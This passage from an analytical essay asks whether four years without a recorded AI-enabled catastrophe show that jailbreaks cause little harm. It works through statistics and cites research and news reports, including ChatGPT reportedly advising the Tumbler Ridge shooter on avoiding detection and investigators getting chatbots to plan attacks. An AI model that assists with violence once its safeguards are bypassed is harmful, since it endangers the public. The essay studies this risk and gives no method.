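Incident databases cover a wider range of harm, but they also define incidents broadly. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of alleged harms and near misses that implicate an AI system. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Either definition could include a crash caused by a self-driving car as well as a fraud planned with a chatbot.

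The number of entries is a poor measure of harm. The dating-app network, which reached at least 25,000 people, could be one entry, and a single faked photograph could be another. An entry can also show that an AI system was involved without showing that the harm depended on it.

To isolate the harm that jailbreaks add, a database would have to record answers to the third and fourth questions for each incident. Usually, only the provider's logs can show whether the model first refused and what the attacker did next. The provider could also give the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon finding on Claude Fable 5. Investigators would still have to judge whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI.

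## What the absence of a recorded catastrophe shows

As of December 8, 2026, there is no public record of a chemical, biological or computer attack that killed large numbers of people with an AI model's help. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come.

However, the attacker in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died in February 2026, had used a chatbot. AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes chat logs, quoted in a court filing, in which ChatGPT repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence. OpenAI had closed her account eight months before the attack for discussing gun violence, but she signed in with another account, and ChatGPT advised her on avoiding detection.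 OpenAI did not immediately comment on the filing. Because the filing is part of a lawsuit, it includes only the logs one side selected. The logs can't show whether she would have attacked without the chatbot.

Whether a catastrophe has occurred depends partly on the definition. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge are well below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's and New York's laws on advanced AI. The Binance theft exceeds their $1 billion threshold for damage, although it is unclear how much the hijacked AI tool contributed.

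A count of disasters also leaves out plots that the police stop. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes the arrest of a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning.

### The argument from few disasters

Those who think jailbreaks do little harm can argue as follows:

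1. Jailbreaks have been widely available since soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.
2. Some of the people who could have used them wanted to cause serious harm.
3. If jailbreaks made catastrophes much more likely, at least one would probably have happened by now.
4. None has, so the danger is small.

Research papers sometimes treat it as established that jailbroken models have caused little real-world harm. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, write that such harm "remains rather limited" and perhaps does not exist. They cite two earlier works, neither of which measured harm.

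One of these, *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023), is about a different problem, in which text from an outside source, such as an email, overrides the instructions an application's developer gave the model. Willison wrote that it is "not a crisis" if someone tricks a model whose output only that person will see, but warned that the same weakness becomes dangerous once a model can send emails or run code.

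In the other work, *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) said that such attacks might seem academic, but only because applications at the time just returned text. They expected any system that could act on a user's behalf to be open to harmful attacks. Models now routinely act as agents, so the condition both works relied on no longer holds. Panfilov and colleagues also expect practical dangers as agents improve.

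Van hamme's *Jailbreaking* defends the argument more directly: "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" It argues that a jailbroken answer contained little that a search engine or textbook could not provide, and that serious attackers would find it easier to modify an open-weight model than to keep finding new jailbreaks. But Van hamme calls the modest impact temporary, and the second point concerns which model attackers choose, not whether AI helps them.

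CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026) makes a more cautious version of this argument. It predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Such effects could still add up to considerable harm, spread over many smaller attacks and a great deal of propaganda.

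### What four quiet years can rule out

The third step of the argument depends on how often catastrophes would happen if the danger were real. If they occur independently and at a constant average rate, then

*chance of no events in T years = e^(−rate × T)*

This chance falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by *T* is about 3. After *T* years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*T* a year, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the four years since ChatGPT came out, the bound is 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. If one existing incident counted as a catastrophe, the bound would rise to about 1.2 a year.

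The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. Much lower rates fit the record better, but the record gives little basis for choosing among them. The last column below is for someone who starts out thinking that the rate in the first column and no risk at all are equally likely.

| True rate of catastrophes | Chance of none in four years | Belief in "no risk" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
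| 1 a year | 2% | 98% |
| 0.75 a year | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 4 years | 37% | 73% |
| 1 in 10 years | 67% | 60% |
| 1.2 in 100 years | 95% | 51% |

The last row matches the 1.2 percentage points of yearly epidemic risk that the biosecurity experts' medians attributed to AI. Four years without a recorded catastrophe should barely change anyone's mind about that estimate, since the upper bound would fall below it only after about 250 such years. The much longer record from before chatbots is evidence about the baseline risk, but not about how much AI adds to it.

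The record is far more informative about fraud. Random variation in the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025 would be only about 1% either way, so a large change would be obvious within a year. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, so AI could have doubled them only if something else pushed them down at the same time. An AI contribution of a few percent could easily go unnoticed among changes in reporting and in the crimes themselves. More years of data alone would not show which losses AI caused.

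### Damage concentrated in rare events

Rare catastrophes could still account for most of the expected harm. Damage is heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total, as with earthquakes and pandemics. In this invented example, the largest attacks are the rarest but contribute the most expected deaths.

| Kind of attack | Average frequency | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year | Chance of none in four years |
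|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 a year | 1 | 100 | almost 0% |
| Large | 1 in 10 years | 1,000 | 100 | 67% |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.6% |

The true average is 1,200 deaths a year. Two thirds of four-year periods would contain only small attacks, and someone relying on the record from one of those periods would estimate about 100 deaths a year.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history covers only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance specialists independently estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do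 something similar for terrorism. In 2024, a federal program asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

People can also use heavy tails to justify almost any level of alarm, because a large enough imagined death toll outweighs any small probability. In the example, changing the frequency of extreme attacks from one in 1,000 years to one in 100,000 would cut the expected total from 1,200 deaths a year to 210. Four years of data can't show which frequency is right. Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed scenarios can also reduce excessive pessimism, since specialists can examine each step and give implausible ones less weight. But nobody could check those judgements against outcomes for a long time.

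### The delay before harm

Four years of jailbreaks have not given every kind of attacker enough time to carry out an attack. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge carried out the shooting eight months after losing her first ChatGPT account. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a *Mother Jones* investigation that found she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Building a biological weapon would probably take longer than preparing a shooting.

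Suppose models first became good enough to help with a certain weapon 18 months ago, and a project takes a year. Only people who started in the first six months could have finished by now. The rule of three then applies to half a year instead of four years, and the upper bound rises from 0.75 to six events per year.

For computer crime, the delay can be very short. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attacker who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A few months without a certain kind of computer attack is therefore better evidence than a few months without a biological one, provided victims notice and report such attacks.

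Public attribution also takes time. In September, seven months after the shooting, MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) covered new details of the chatbot's role, and the filing described by AP added more in December. If an attack leads to no lawsuit and no chat logs survive, the public might never learn that AI was involved.

### Whether the record applies to stronger models

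The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's. If the rate had doubled every year, most of the risk would fall in the latest year, and four years without a recorded catastrophe would give an upper bound of about 1.6 expected catastrophes for that year and 3.2 for the next.

Anthropic's report gives some reason to think conditions are changing quickly. In it, the company says that an activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, and that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This judgement has no comparison group to support it, but it concerns completed attacks rather than test scores.

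Anthropic found no malicious computer activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. This may be because of their safeguards or because they had been available only briefly. If attackers had begun an average of one detectable operation a month during Fable 5's two months of public availability, the chance of seeing none would be 14%. Some misuse may have escaped detection, especially if it resembled ordinary programming. Attackers also may not have needed the strongest models, since Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were good enough for the thefts in the report.

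Stronger models might also become harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for human attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Attacks became much less successful once the target scored higher than the attacker on a broad knowledge test. The team forecast that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will do worse against future models. But stronger models were also better attackers, so a person could use a new open-weight model to attack an existing protected one.

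Ordinary users can still misuse leading chatbots, despite the forecast. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. The investigators did not carry out the plans, so the result is evidence only about the chance of getting past the safeguards.

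### Materials, skill and motive

Sceptics can accept that models are improving and still expect few catastrophes, because much of what an attacker needs does not come from a chatbot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies and concludes that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. It notes that getting information is only an early stage, after which an attacker needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and it cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

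Their review is now mostly outdated as a guide to what models can do. Its point about physical work has held up better, since very few novices completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. However, that trial could easily have failed to detect a substantial benefit from AI.

Motive reduces the numbers further, because hardly anyone with the skills to make a weapon wants to. But the expected number of attempts still grows with the number of capable people. Suppose one capable person in a million attempts an attack each year. With 30,000 capable people, the expected number of attempts would be 0.03 a year. If AI raised the number of capable people to 300,000, it would be 0.3 a year, and there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no attempt in four years. Four years without an attempt would therefore be unsurprising even after a tenfold increase in risk.

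The need for materials and skill is a good reason to expect few biological catastrophes, but it is a much weaker obstacle to other crimes. A shooting requires no laboratory, and a hacker can do nearly everything at a computer. Broekaret and Clarke, who criticize both visions of pandemonium and naive optimism, point out that tools that make planning easier are especially useful to lone attackers inspired by al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and that violent extremists have already used AI for operational planning. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

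### What would count as evidence

Waiting for a catastrophe would settle the question slowly, and only after the harm was done. Serious attempts should be more common than successes, so counting them can narrow the range sooner. Suppose that one serious attempt in 20 succeeds and that investigators discover half of all attempts. Four years without a discovered attempt would then give an upper bound of 0.75 discovered attempts a year, which implies at most 1.5 attempts and 0.075 successes a year. This bound on successes is a tenth of the one from counting catastrophes alone, but it depends on knowing the success and detection rates.

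Cases can be counted only if companies and police publish what they find. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse for developing biological weapons. The earlier lack of published cases was therefore weak evidence that nobody was trying.

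The case that the danger is small would be much stronger if large trials with current models found little or no uplift in physical work, and if monitoring with a tested detection rate found few serious attempts. Several years without a rise in attempts would also strengthen it, particularly once open-weight models match today's strongest ones, because safeguards could then no longer explain the lack of a rise.

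The case for a serious danger would be stronger if novices in a trial completed a whole sequence of laboratory work that a comparison group could not. A failed plot could be almost as informative if there were logs of a model helping the attacker complete a step they had previously failed. An attack in which someone merely consulted a chatbot would be much weaker evidence. The Belfer Center paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.
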